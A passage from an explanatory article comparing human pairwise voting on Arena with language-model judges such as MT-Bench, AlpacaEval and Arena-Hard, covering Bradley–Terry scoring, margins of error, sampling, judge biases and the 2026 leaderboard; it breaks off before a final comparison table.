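# Human pairwise comparisons and language-model judges for ranking chat models: how reliable is each?

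## Two ways to rank chat models, and what reliability means

Chat models are language models trained to answer people in conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known, and there are hundreds of others. Anyone choosing among them, or checking whether a new version is better than the last, needs a way to rank them. The two main ways are to have people read two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and to have a language model judge the answers instead.

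### Why chat has no answer key

A model's answer is easy to mark when the correct answer is known beforehand. In MMLU, a long-standing multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a program compares the letter the model picked with the letter on the answer key. Most of what people ask a chat model has no such key. One test question from 2023 asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A program can check the first letter of each sentence, but it can't check whether the post is engaging by comparing it with a key.

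Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, dismissed them for open-ended questions, where two excellent posts about Hawaii, for example, might not share a sentence. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, went further and argued that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish and sometimes unattainable. They also objected that the questions in fixed tests leak into training data over time, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

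Zheng and colleagues were concerned that tests like MMLU could not properly distinguish fine-tuned chat models from the raw models underneath, even though users strongly preferred the fine-tuned ones. They gave an example in which a reader can choose the better answer without an answer key. It compared LLaMA-13B, a raw model from Meta, with Vicuna-13B, their own fine-tuned version of it. Both models correctly answered a question about what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. The user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B gave "increasing the money supply" as all three examples, with small additions. Vicuna-13B wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

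So human preference became the standard, partly on principle and partly for lack of an alternative. Zheng and colleagues regard it as a direct measure of a chatbot's usefulness, and people can state a preference between any two answers, including those that no program can mark. But human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, which is why researchers use language models as a substitute.

### The two procedures

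The main example of human voting is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. If neither is clearly better, the visitor can keep chatting with both. The visitor then votes for one of them, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. Each vote is a pairwise comparison, a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Arena ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to millions of votes. This gives each chat model one strength score, and the difference between two chat models' scores determines the probability that one beats the other.

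The other procedure uses a model judge, a language model prompted to compare or score other models' answers. The literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge". The classic example is MT-Bench, a 2023 set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from creative writing to coding. Each model under test answers the questions, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judges the answers. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4 either picks the better of two answers, with ties allowed, or grades a single answer out of ten. The grade is an absolute score, and this method is known as "pointwise" or "single-answer" grading. GPT-4 also writes out its reasons, so a person can check them.

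### Who judges, and what they have to decide

Ranking chat models involves two separate choices that people often treat as one. The first is who judges the answers, and the second is whether the judge compares two answers or scores one answer.

| | Which of two answers is better? | What grade does this answer deserve? |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Arena | Human rating scales, such as annotators grading each answer from 1 to 5 |
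| **A model** | MT-Bench pairwise judging | MT-Bench scoring |

Comparing human pairwise votes with a model judge's scores changes both who judges and how they judge. Any advantage of the human votes might then come from the people or from the pairwise format. Chiang and colleagues had Arena's visitors compare answers because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. For example, two people who think equally well of an answer might give it a seven and a five. Experiments are needed to test whether this argument for pairwise comparison also applies to a single model that grades everything itself.

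An early leaderboard, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), shows how this confusion arises. LMSYS, the research collective that started both Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, published Arena ratings from 42,000 human votes next to MT-Bench scores from GPT-4. The two measures put the 20 models that had both in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Only 13 of the 190 possible pairs of models were in opposite order.

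One of those 13 pairs was GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude-v1, two of the strongest models of the day. GPT-3.5-turbo scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, 7.94 to 7.90, but trailed on Arena by 48 points, 1130 to 1178, a gap at which Claude-v1 should win about 57% of their matchups. GPT-4 may favor different answers than people do, or grades out of ten may hide a small difference that a direct comparison would reveal. The prompts also differed, since MT-Bench has 80 fixed questions and Arena's visitors type whatever they like. The 0.04-point difference on MT-Bench may also simply be noise. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by having GPT-4 compare the same pairs of answers that people had compared.

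### Four tests of reliability

"Reliable" has several meanings, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another. Agreement with other judges gets the most attention. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two judges, given the same pairs of answers, reach the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another. Agreement rates depend on how researchers count ties, so two rates are comparable only if ties were counted the same way.

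Consistency is roughly how often a judge repeats its own verdict. Researchers usually check it by showing the judge the same two answers in the opposite order, or by running the same judgment again. In a deliberately hard version of this test, with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time. That is a modest figure, though a person might have struggled to see any difference between the answers in some of those pairs. Zheng and colleagues warned that a highly consistent judge is not necessarily highly accurate.

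Judgments can also be systematically biased, meaning that their errors lean in the same direction. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality. Human voters can have both of these biases, but only model judges can have self-preference, a tendency to favour their own answers more than the quality warrants. Statisticians can correct for some biases afterwards. Arena's style control, for example, adds differences in length and formatting to the ranking model so that the scores reflect preference with those features held equal.

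The remaining test is whether the ranking is stable, meaning that the models would stay in the same order after, for example, a new batch of votes or an attempt to rig the result. A ranking can be very stable even when single verdicts are close to random. Suppose every voter has a 55% chance of preferring model A to model B. Two voters will then agree only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), barely more often than by chance. But over 10,000 votes, the standard error of A's win rate is about half a percentage point. A's lead over an even split is five points, ten times the standard error, so there is no serious doubt about which model the voters prefer.

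More votes do not reduce bias. A judge that always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and produce a stable ranking, but more votes from it would make the wrong order look more certain.

### A reliable measure of what?

Validity is a different property. A measurement is valid if it tracks what one wants to know. Even a flawless, unbiased measure of people's preferences tells us only what they prefer. The company behind Arena, then called LMArena, acknowledged this when it described its leaderboard as a guide to "which AI models people genuinely prefer". The Next Web (2026) also distinguished preference from factual correctness.

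The Federal Reserve example shows the difference. Vicuna-13B's answer was that interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Fed buys bonds. This is backwards, because buying bonds pushes their prices up and interest rates down. GPT-4, as judge, rated the answer relevant and accurate, and ranked it above LLaMA-13B's. The preference was sensible, because LLaMA-13B's answer was useless, but the judgment about accuracy was wrong. Plenty of human voters would probably have missed the mistake too.

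A model judge measures correctness less directly than human votes do, because researchers usually check it against those votes. Even a judge that always matched people would, on that evidence, be only as good a guide to correctness as people's preferences are. A judge can also add its own errors. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked directly but graded wrongly after reading other models' wrong answers.

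How much this matters depends on the prompt. For the Hawaii post, whether readers like it is most of what we need to know. For a question about drug doses, a pleasant answer with the wrong number is worse than no answer, and a voter who doesn't know the right number can't penalise the error.

### Origins and present use

Both procedures came from LMSYS's need to test its own model, Vicuna. When LMSYS released Vicuna in 2023, it had GPT-4 grade the answers to questions that GPT-4 had also written. This gave win rates, but no good way to add new models to a ranking. Arena opened in late April. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced it on 3 May in *Chatbot Arena*, with nine openly available models, 4,700 votes and Vicuna-13B in first place. Within weeks, a research paper introduced Arena and MT-Bench together and used human votes to check the model judge.

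The two methods have served different purposes from the start. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, also from 2023, presented MT-Bench as a fast check on new models such as Llama 2 and Claude 2, while Arena's ratings caught up slowly as votes came in. That is largely still true in 2026. A developer can run a model judge privately on every new version, whereas an Arena ranking requires votes from many people. The procedure is still in use, but GPT-4 is long out of date, so the 2023 figures describe a much weaker judge than those now available.

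Arena moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said the move was meant to give it more independence. Arena became a company in 2025 and began selling its data that September, when LMArena's *AI Evaluations* offered businesses and model developers analysis of how models perform with real users. It dropped "LM" from its name on 28 January 2026, according to the news index on its website, and explained in the announcement that it had outgrown those letters.

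Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, reported in June 2026 that Arena, the company he runs, had passed $100 million in annualised revenue, with more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly visitors. Customers pay according to how much they use, so this income does not recur automatically, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. By October investors had valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Scale AI, a data-labelling firm, launched a competing ranking in September 2025, with votes from contributors in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

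Arena therefore ranks the companies that pay it. Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and Arena's *FAQ* confirms that they often test several variants before one goes public. As safeguards, Arena says it treats all models alike and publishes scores only for those that are publicly available. When it became a company, LMArena correctly called neutrality essential to its success, but any rating agency would say the same.

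Arena has also started to measure things other than preference. In its newer tests, AI agents carry out long tasks with many steps, and Arena records whether they finish them and how often they make things up.

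## Collecting blind human comparisons and turning them into a ranking

A single Arena vote records only that one person preferred one answer to another. Arena hides the models' names during voting, then combines millions of votes into one table of scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952.

### From prompt to vote

Arena ranks models using only votes from its anonymous Battle Mode and, since May 2026, from a similar test inside ordinary chats. In Battle Mode, Arena draws two models to answer whatever the visitor types. Chiang and colleagues wanted the questions to be as varied as those in real use, and thought the freedom to ask anything would attract people to a free service. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes in more than 100 languages. English accounted for 77% of the conversations, and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns.

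After the visitor votes for an answer, "tie" or "both are bad" and sees the models' names, the software draws a new pair, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, describes much the same sequence as the 2024 paper. Visitors can pick two named models and vote between them in a separate mode, but Arena leaves those votes out of the ranking.

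Visitors can break anonymity during a conversation, for instance by asking a model who made it. Chiang and colleagues therefore searched for the names of models and companies, such as GPT or Anthropic, and dropped any conversation that contained one, though this can't catch voters who recognise a model by its style. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company rebuilt its data processing in January 2026 to apply the name filter more consistently, and the rankings barely changed. Other filters remove votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns and the rare battles in which a model is paired with itself.

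The newer votes come from people who were chatting with a single model of their choice. Arena's software turns 10% of those sessions into a battle between two randomly drawn models. These prompts tend to be longer and harder, and each follows an earlier conversation. Arena discards the battle if the user skips the vote, so none of these votes is a tie. Arena found that voters were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

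### What the randomisation protects against

Hiding the names protects against reputation. Someone who believes that Claude writes well might prefer any answer with Claude's name on it.

Shuffling the screen positions protects against position bias. Suppose 10% of voters always click the left answer without reading, and a model wins 60% of the time among everyone else. Its recorded win rate would be 64% if it always appeared on the left and 54% if it always appeared on the right. With random placement it is 59%. The careless votes then favour no model, but they still shrink the gaps between models slightly.

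Besides spreading the bias evenly across models, a statistician can remove it by adding a term for the left-hand side to the ranking model and estimating that term along with the scores. Arena does this for votes from converted chats, and adds another term for models from the same company as the model in the earlier conversation. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, took the same precautions in a smaller arena for AI agents that analyse data. They hid the agents' names, randomised their positions, and estimated any remaining preference for one position when they studied what voters liked.

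Drawing the opponents at random protects against lopsided matchups. If visitors chose both models, a model's fans could set it against weak rivals. Programmers might also pick models known for coding, whereas random draws give every model roughly the same mix of questions and voters. DSArena's users choose one of the two models, though they can't tell which answer came from it.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gives most public models the same chance of selection but allows new and leading ones to be selected more often. It also requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available. Some models therefore face stronger opponents than others. Raw win rates would be misleading because winning 60% of battles against the ten best models is much harder than winning 60% against the ten worst.

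### The Bradley–Terry model

Bradley–Terry handles this by giving each chat model a single strength score. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change any probability. Chiang and colleagues therefore fix one model's score at zero so that the others have definite values. The formula is simpler when written as odds. The odds that A beats B are e^(a − b), so the odds that A beats C are the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C.

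Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats model C in 60 of 100. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in both matchups. A's odds against C are then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a win probability of 2.25/3.25, or 69%. Nobody has compared A with C yet, so the 69% is a prediction. It assumes that one score per model is enough to describe people's preferences, and further votes can test that assumption.

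Arena publishes its scores on a scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The lead in points is 400 × log₁₀(odds). Odds of 1.5 come to about 70 points, so A is 70 points above B and about 141 above C. Small leads on this scale mean very little:

| Lead in points | Chance of winning a vote |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 70 | 60% |
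| 141 | 69% |
| 400 | 91% |

Real votes never fit together as neatly as those in the example, so Arena's software uses maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Each vote adds a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability of its result under a given set of scores. The penalty is 0.11 if the winner had a 90% chance of winning and 2.30 if it had a 10% chance. The best scores are those with the smallest total penalty. A tie can count as half a win for each side.

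Now suppose people do compare A with C, and A wins only 55 of 100 votes instead of the predicted 69. No set of three scores can reproduce win rates of 60%, 60% and 55%. The best fit puts A 35 points above B, and B 35 points above C, which implies that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. Each rate is off by about five percentage points, but the fit still gives the correct total wins for each model, with 115 for A, 100 for B and 85 for C. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood always matches each competitor's total wins, but not necessarily its record against each opponent.

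The method cannot give a finite score to a model that has won every battle, because a higher score always fits such a record better. This is a practical concern when votes are scarce. Sun and colleagues had 2,038 votes on 12 models, so they added a small penalty that pulls extreme scores towards the average.

News reports often call Arena's scores Elo ratings, after the chess system that Arena used at first. Elo adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so the result depends on the order of the games. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) says that this kind of score never converges, which is both a benefit and a drawback. The score can follow a player who improves, but it never settles on a fixed value. A released chat model, unlike a chess player, mostly stays the same, so it makes more sense to fit all the votes at once.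 Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry, which does this, because it gives better estimates.

### Correcting for uneven sampling

Showing some pairs more often than others can change the scores even if preferences stay the same. Suppose A, B and C have the same win rates as before (60%, 60% and 55%), but A and C are compared 1,000 times instead of 100. The A–C votes now have the most influence on the fit, and A's lead over C drops from 70 points to 40.

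Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair. If A and C meet ten times as often as the other pairs, each vote between them gets a tenth of the weight, and A's lead returns to 70 points. The scores then estimate what they would have been if every pair had been equally likely to appear. The weighting matters because Bradley–Terry only approximates people's preferences. If it described them perfectly, the weighting would make no difference on average.

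The weighting keeps Arena's scores unbiased only if every pair of models has some chance of being compared directly, so Arena's claim that it works for any sampling probabilities is too strong. A model that Arena retired in 2023 can't be compared directly with one released in 2026, and the fit links them only through a chain of models in between. Vicuna-13B led the first table in May 2023 and was still listed in November 2026, in 393rd place out of 427. Its distance from the current leaders depends heavily on the Bradley–Terry assumption. This hardly affects the comparisons people care about, which are between recent models that are compared directly.

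Reweighting also can't add information, so a model with few votes still has a wide margin of error. Outsiders can check the calculation because LMArena has released some of the votes and published the ranking code, including the reweighting, as an open-source package called Arena-Rank.

### Margins of error and ranks

A different batch of voters would have produced slightly different scores, and the bootstrap estimates how different. A computer draws a new set of votes at random from the existing ones, with some votes appearing more than once and others not at all, and fits the scores again. After hundreds of rounds, the spread of a model's refitted scores shows how much its score depends on chance. Sun and colleagues ran 500 rounds to get their 95% confidence intervals.

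The bootstrap is slow because it refits the scores to millions of votes hundreds of times. Chiang and colleagues compared it with "sandwich" standard errors, which are calculated from a formula that places a measure of how much the votes vary between two copies of a matrix describing how precisely the votes determine the scores. These errors remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is only roughly right. Chiang and colleagues chose the sandwich intervals because they were narrower in simulations with many votes. When they generated artificial votes from known scores, the intervals contained those scores about as often as they should. Arena-Rank also calculates its intervals directly, which helped make it more than 30 times faster than the old code.

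An interval of either kind covers only the luck of which votes came in, not any bias that the voters share.

Chiang and colleagues then ranked each model at one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Overlapping intervals therefore don't lower a model's rank. Strictly, the rule needs wider intervals that are likely to contain all the true scores at once, because about 21 of 427 separate 95% intervals would be expected to miss the true score.

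Several models could share a rank under that rule. Arena now gives each model its own "raw rank", based on the score alone, and adds a "rank spread". The best rank in the spread follows the old rule. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of this model's interval.

### Choosing which pairs to show

One more vote on a pair that has already met a thousand times tells us almost nothing new. Chiang and colleagues designed an adaptive sampling rule that takes this into account. It draws each pair with a probability proportional to

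√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes on that pair so far and v measures how much those votes vary. The expression is the amount by which one more vote would shrink the pair's margin of error. If v is the same for both, a pair with 100 votes comes up about 31 times as often as a pair with 1,000.

To measure how many votes adaptive sampling saves, they fitted scores to 213,576 real votes, treated those scores as the truth and simulated new votes from them. The win matrix lists the win rate for every pair of models. Estimating it to a precision of 0.2 took 6,800 votes with random sampling and 4,400 with adaptive sampling, a saving of 35%. Estimating the Bradley–Terry scores to a precision of 0.3, about 52 rating points, took 17,200 votes with random sampling and 16,400 with adaptive sampling, a saving of less than 5%.

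The likely reason is that a vote between models A and B helps estimate only one entry in the win matrix, but it helps place both models relative to every other model on the score scale. There are also far fewer scores than matrix entries to estimate. The 427 models on the November 2026 table form 90,951 pairs but need only 426 scores, since one is fixed. A leaderboard ranks by score, so adaptive sampling saves it very little.

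This rule isn't in Arena's published policy, which describes mostly uniform sampling with extra draws for certain models. An earlier LMArena policy gave a model five times the usual sampling weight until it had 3,000 votes, which mainly gets new models into the ranking sooner.

### How many votes it takes

The number of votes needed depends on the size of the difference that someone wants to detect. For two evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate after n votes is about 0.5/√n, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. To bring the margin down to 2 percentage points:

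1.96 × 0.5 / √n = 0.02, so n ≈ 2,400

On Arena's scale, 2 percentage points is about 14 rating points. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many votes, so a margin of 1 percentage point needs about 9,600 votes.

The same arithmetic puts the margin for any score in the table at roughly 680 divided by the square root of the model's vote count. For a model with 4,262 votes, this gives about 10 points, which matches Arena's published margin. For a model with 27,193 votes, it gives 4 points, while Arena publishes 5. The estimate is slightly too small for heavily tested models, partly because it treats the opponents' scores as known.

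Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and says it typically collects more. With 1,000 votes, the margin would be more than 20 points. DSArena's 2,038 votes gave each of its 12 models about 340 comparisons on average, for a margin of around 37 points by the same shortcut. A margin that wide is small enough to separate a strong agent from a weak one, but too large to separate two that are close.

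### Reading the 2026 leaderboard

In early September 2026, the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard were both from Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 had 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's tables on a Chinese technology news site. A two-point lead implies that Fable 5 would win only 50.3% of their matchups, and the margins of error are too wide to show which model would actually win more often.

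Just shrinking the margin of error to the size of the lead would take about 116,000 direct votes between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. At the time, Fable 5 had 27,189 votes against all opponents, and Opus 4.6 had 72,099. The text leaderboard's total rose from 9,191,536 votes on 18 November (Arena, 2026) to 9,241,799 four days later. At that rate, collecting enough votes for this one comparison would take about nine days, even if every text vote on the site went to it.

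By late November three new Google models had taken the top places. These are some of the scores that IT之家 reported on 23 November, with the win rate that each gap implies:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Chance that the leader beats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
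| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52.3% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 53.0% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 53.7% |

The leader has the fewest votes of these six models, so its score is the least certain. Its interval, 1517 to 1537, overlaps those of Argon and Neon, so by Arena's rule any of the three could be first. But this rule is cautious, and overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good. Argon's interval overlaps Muse Wonder's, for example, but Argon is probably better liked. Its score is 9 points higher, and the margin of error on that gap is only about 8 points (√(5² + 6²)) if the two errors are independent.

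On 30 November, IT之家 again reported 1527 points for Carbon and 1520 for Argon. Arena (2026) gave this lead on its overview page as "7 points above rank 2", without a margin of error. With a lead of that size, people would prefer Argon's answer to Carbon's in 49 of every 100 comparisons.

Even the gap between first and tenth place is only 26 points. Someone who picked the tenth model over the first would still get the answer voters prefer about 46% of the time. Models further down the table trail the leader by much more, and those gaps are easier to trust. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, had 1,305 points in November, 222 fewer than the leader, which implies the leader would win 78% of their matchups.

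New models' scores can also move quickly. Arena listed Gemini 4 Neon (High) at 1,518 points on 18 November and 1,513 five days later. The drop is well within the model's margin of 9 points, so it needn't mean that voters had changed their minds. Arena labels a new model's score "preliminary" if it collected the votes before the model's public release, and keeps the label until enough fresh votes have come in.

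## Running a model judge: the MT-Bench procedure

Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. With MT-Bench, a developer can score a new model as soon as it has answered the 80 questions and GPT-4 has graded the answers.

### Eighty questions with follow-ups

Zheng and colleagues wrote the questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, maths, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. They aimed to cover common uses of a chatbot with questions hard enough to separate good models from mediocre ones.

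Every question has a second turn. In one maths question, the user gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then asks for x such that f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 32 − 18 − 14 = 0, a correct first answer also gives a solution to the second part. Other follow-ups make no sense without the first answer. For example, after explaining how GDP, inflation and unemployment are related, the model has to explain it "again like I'm five".

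Sorting the questions into categories helps show where a model is weak. Vicuna-13B won 47.5% of its comparisons in the humanities but only 18% in maths.

### From answers to a score

In pairwise mode, GPT-4 reads the question and two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. It is instructed to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names. It writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as a code for A, B or a tie.

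A program reads the judge's verdict code, so it can't use an answer in the wrong format. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B as a judge, it broke the format in 22.5% of cases with the default prompt and in 78.8% with another prompt. GPT-4 made no format errors in the same test.

In single-answer mode, GPT-4 reads one answer, writes a short explanation, and then grades the answer from 1 to 10. Either mode can also use a reference-guided prompt, which gives GPT-4 a reference solution to compare the answers with and narrows the criteria to correctness and helpfulness.

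The published MT-Bench scores come from single-answer grading, mainly because it requires fewer judgments. Comparing 20 models with one another over 160 turns takes 30,400 comparisons (190 pairs of models times 160 turns), or twice as many if GPT-4 judges each pair of answers in both orders. Grading the same models one answer at a time takes 3,200 judgments, and each additional model adds 160.

A model's score is the plain average of its grades. If g₁ and g₂ are the grades for the first and second turns of a question, then

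score = (sum of g₁ + g₂ over all 80 questions) / 160

Each category therefore counts equally, with 20 grades. In 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo's average was only 0.04 higher than Claude-v1's. That lead came to about six points out of a possible 1,600, so grading a single GPT-3.5-turbo answer 4 instead of 10 would have erased it.

### What the judge needs to see

Zheng and colleagues first split the two turns into separate prompts, but GPT-4 had trouble finding each assistant's earlier response when it graded the second turn.

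In one case, the user asked for five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, then for a concrete plan for "your second example". Assistant A's second example was Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and it wrote a plan for that. GPT-4 treated the *Mona Lisa*, from Assistant B's list, as the second example and gave the win to B. Zheng and colleagues report that putting both complete conversations into one prompt greatly reduced such mix-ups, but they didn't publish a count.

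*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* also tested adding three example judgments to the prompt. GPT-4's verdicts became more consistent, but each call cost four times as much and its agreement with people hardly changed, so the MT-Bench procedure leaves the examples out.

### The mathematics test

GPT-4's worst errors as a judge came on questions with a right answer. In one question, Benjamin buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280, but one assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly wrote the sum as 100 + 90 + 90, but added it up to $295 and judged the second assistant right. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the problem on its own, it answered $280.

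Zheng and colleagues tested how often GPT-4 accepted wrong answers as correct, using ten maths questions with answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, which made 20 judgments. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them.

They then told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself, step by step, before looking at the assistants' answers, and failures fell to 6. The instruction can't fully work, because those answers are already in the prompt when GPT-4 starts solving. In one case, the question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The correct answer is 19, which GPT-4 found when asked separately. As a judge, it repeated one assistant's faulty reasoning almost word for word, arrived at 20, and marked the assistant that had answered 19 as wrong.

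The better remedy was to have GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing the assistants' answers, and then paste its solution into the judging prompt as a reference. This reduced failures to 3.

The drop from 14 to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 6 and 3 could be, especially since the 20 judgments cover only ten questions. The reference is the judge's own unchecked answer, so it helps only with problems that the judge can solve alone. Current models would be unlikely to get the problem about Benjamin's books wrong, but any judge will have the same difficulty with questions near the limit of its ability.

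### What MT-Bench made possible

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running MT-Bench costs about $10 per model. Every model gets the same questions, so none benefits from being asked easier ones, as can happen by chance on Arena.

Anyone who reads GPT-4's explanation of its bookstore verdict can see that 100 + 90 + 90 is not 295 and reject the verdict. They couldn't have spotted the mistake from the verdict "B" alone. But the explanations only help if someone reads them, and people use model judges largely to avoid that work.

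Zheng and colleagues also released about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they paid $20 to judge 20 questions. The voters compared answers from six models under nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, and could see a reference solution for some maths and reasoning questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with these voters 85% of the time, while two voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Other researchers can run a new judge on the same answers and compare its judgments with these votes, without recruiting voters.

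### Where MT-Bench runs out

MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a model's average score has a wide margin of error. If the model's grades across the 160 turns have a standard deviation of two points, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × 2 / √160, or 0.3 points. It is somewhat larger if a model that fails the first turn of a question tends to fail the second. Many of the models that people most want to compare have average scores that differ by less than this.

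MT-Bench also left little room for higher scores. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10, judged by itself, and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. A perfect model could have beaten GPT-4 by only 1.01 points, less than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5.

In April 2024, Li and colleagues measured how well MT-Bench separates 20 leading models. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each model's score and counted the pairs of models whose intervals didn't overlap. MT-Bench separated 43 of the 190 pairs (22.6%), while Arena's human votes separated 85.8%.

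The questions are public, so they can leak into training data like those of any other fixed test. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk for every fixed set of prompts in *JudgeArena*, their toolkit for running such tests.

A more basic limit is that MT-Bench scores are a poor measure of knowledge. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on just 3,000 good conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on the full set of about 125,000 conversations raised MMLU to 47.1 but MT-Bench only to 6.00. Their explanation was that a model can quickly learn from a few good conversations the style GPT-4 rates highly. They recommended using both kinds of test, and noted that their own test largely neglected safety and combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one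 score.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

The two best-known successors went back to comparisons. To avoid comparing every pair of models, they compare each model with a single fixed baseline and score it by its win rate.

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which uses 805 single-turn instructions chosen to resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge, so it compares every model's answers with its own. The two answers appear in random order.

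In AlpacaEval, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, answers with one letter and no explanation. The probability it assigned to that letter is used to measure how strongly it preferred the answer. If the probability that the new model's answer is better is 0.7 on one instruction and 0.4 on another, the win rate over the two is their average, 55%. A version that corrects for answer length has been available since 2024.

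Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard to get harder questions without writing them by hand. They started with 200,000 prompts from Arena and removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English. Software sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each prompt out of seven, giving one point for each quality it had, such as being specific, requiring expert knowledge or involving several steps. Li and colleagues dropped every prompt that scored below six and every topic that averaged below five. This removed messages like "hi" and topics like flirty texting, and kept topics like game development and mathematical proofs. They picked 250 of the about 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

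Scoring with GPT-4 Turbo cost about $500. For comparison, Li and colleagues put the cost of GPQA, a set of about 500 expert-written science questions, at over $120,000.

The baseline in the first version was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the usual judge was GPT-4 Turbo. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, as in the second version of Zheng and colleagues' maths test, and then picks one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for answer A to a strong preference for answer B. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model.

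In Arena-Hard's scoring, a slight preference is worth one win and a strong one is worth three, while a tie gives each side half a win. A model that wins two judgments slightly and loses one strongly therefore has two wins and three losses, a win rate of 40%. The software fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results, but since every model is compared only with the baseline, this reproduces each model's win rate.

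In Li and colleagues' test, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the 190 model pairs, and the length-corrected AlpacaEval separated 83.2%. Harder prompts probably explain part of Arena-Hard's advantage. When Li and colleagues compared three pairs of models, the better model's lead tended to grow with the prompt's quality score.

This is how the tests compare as their designers set them up:

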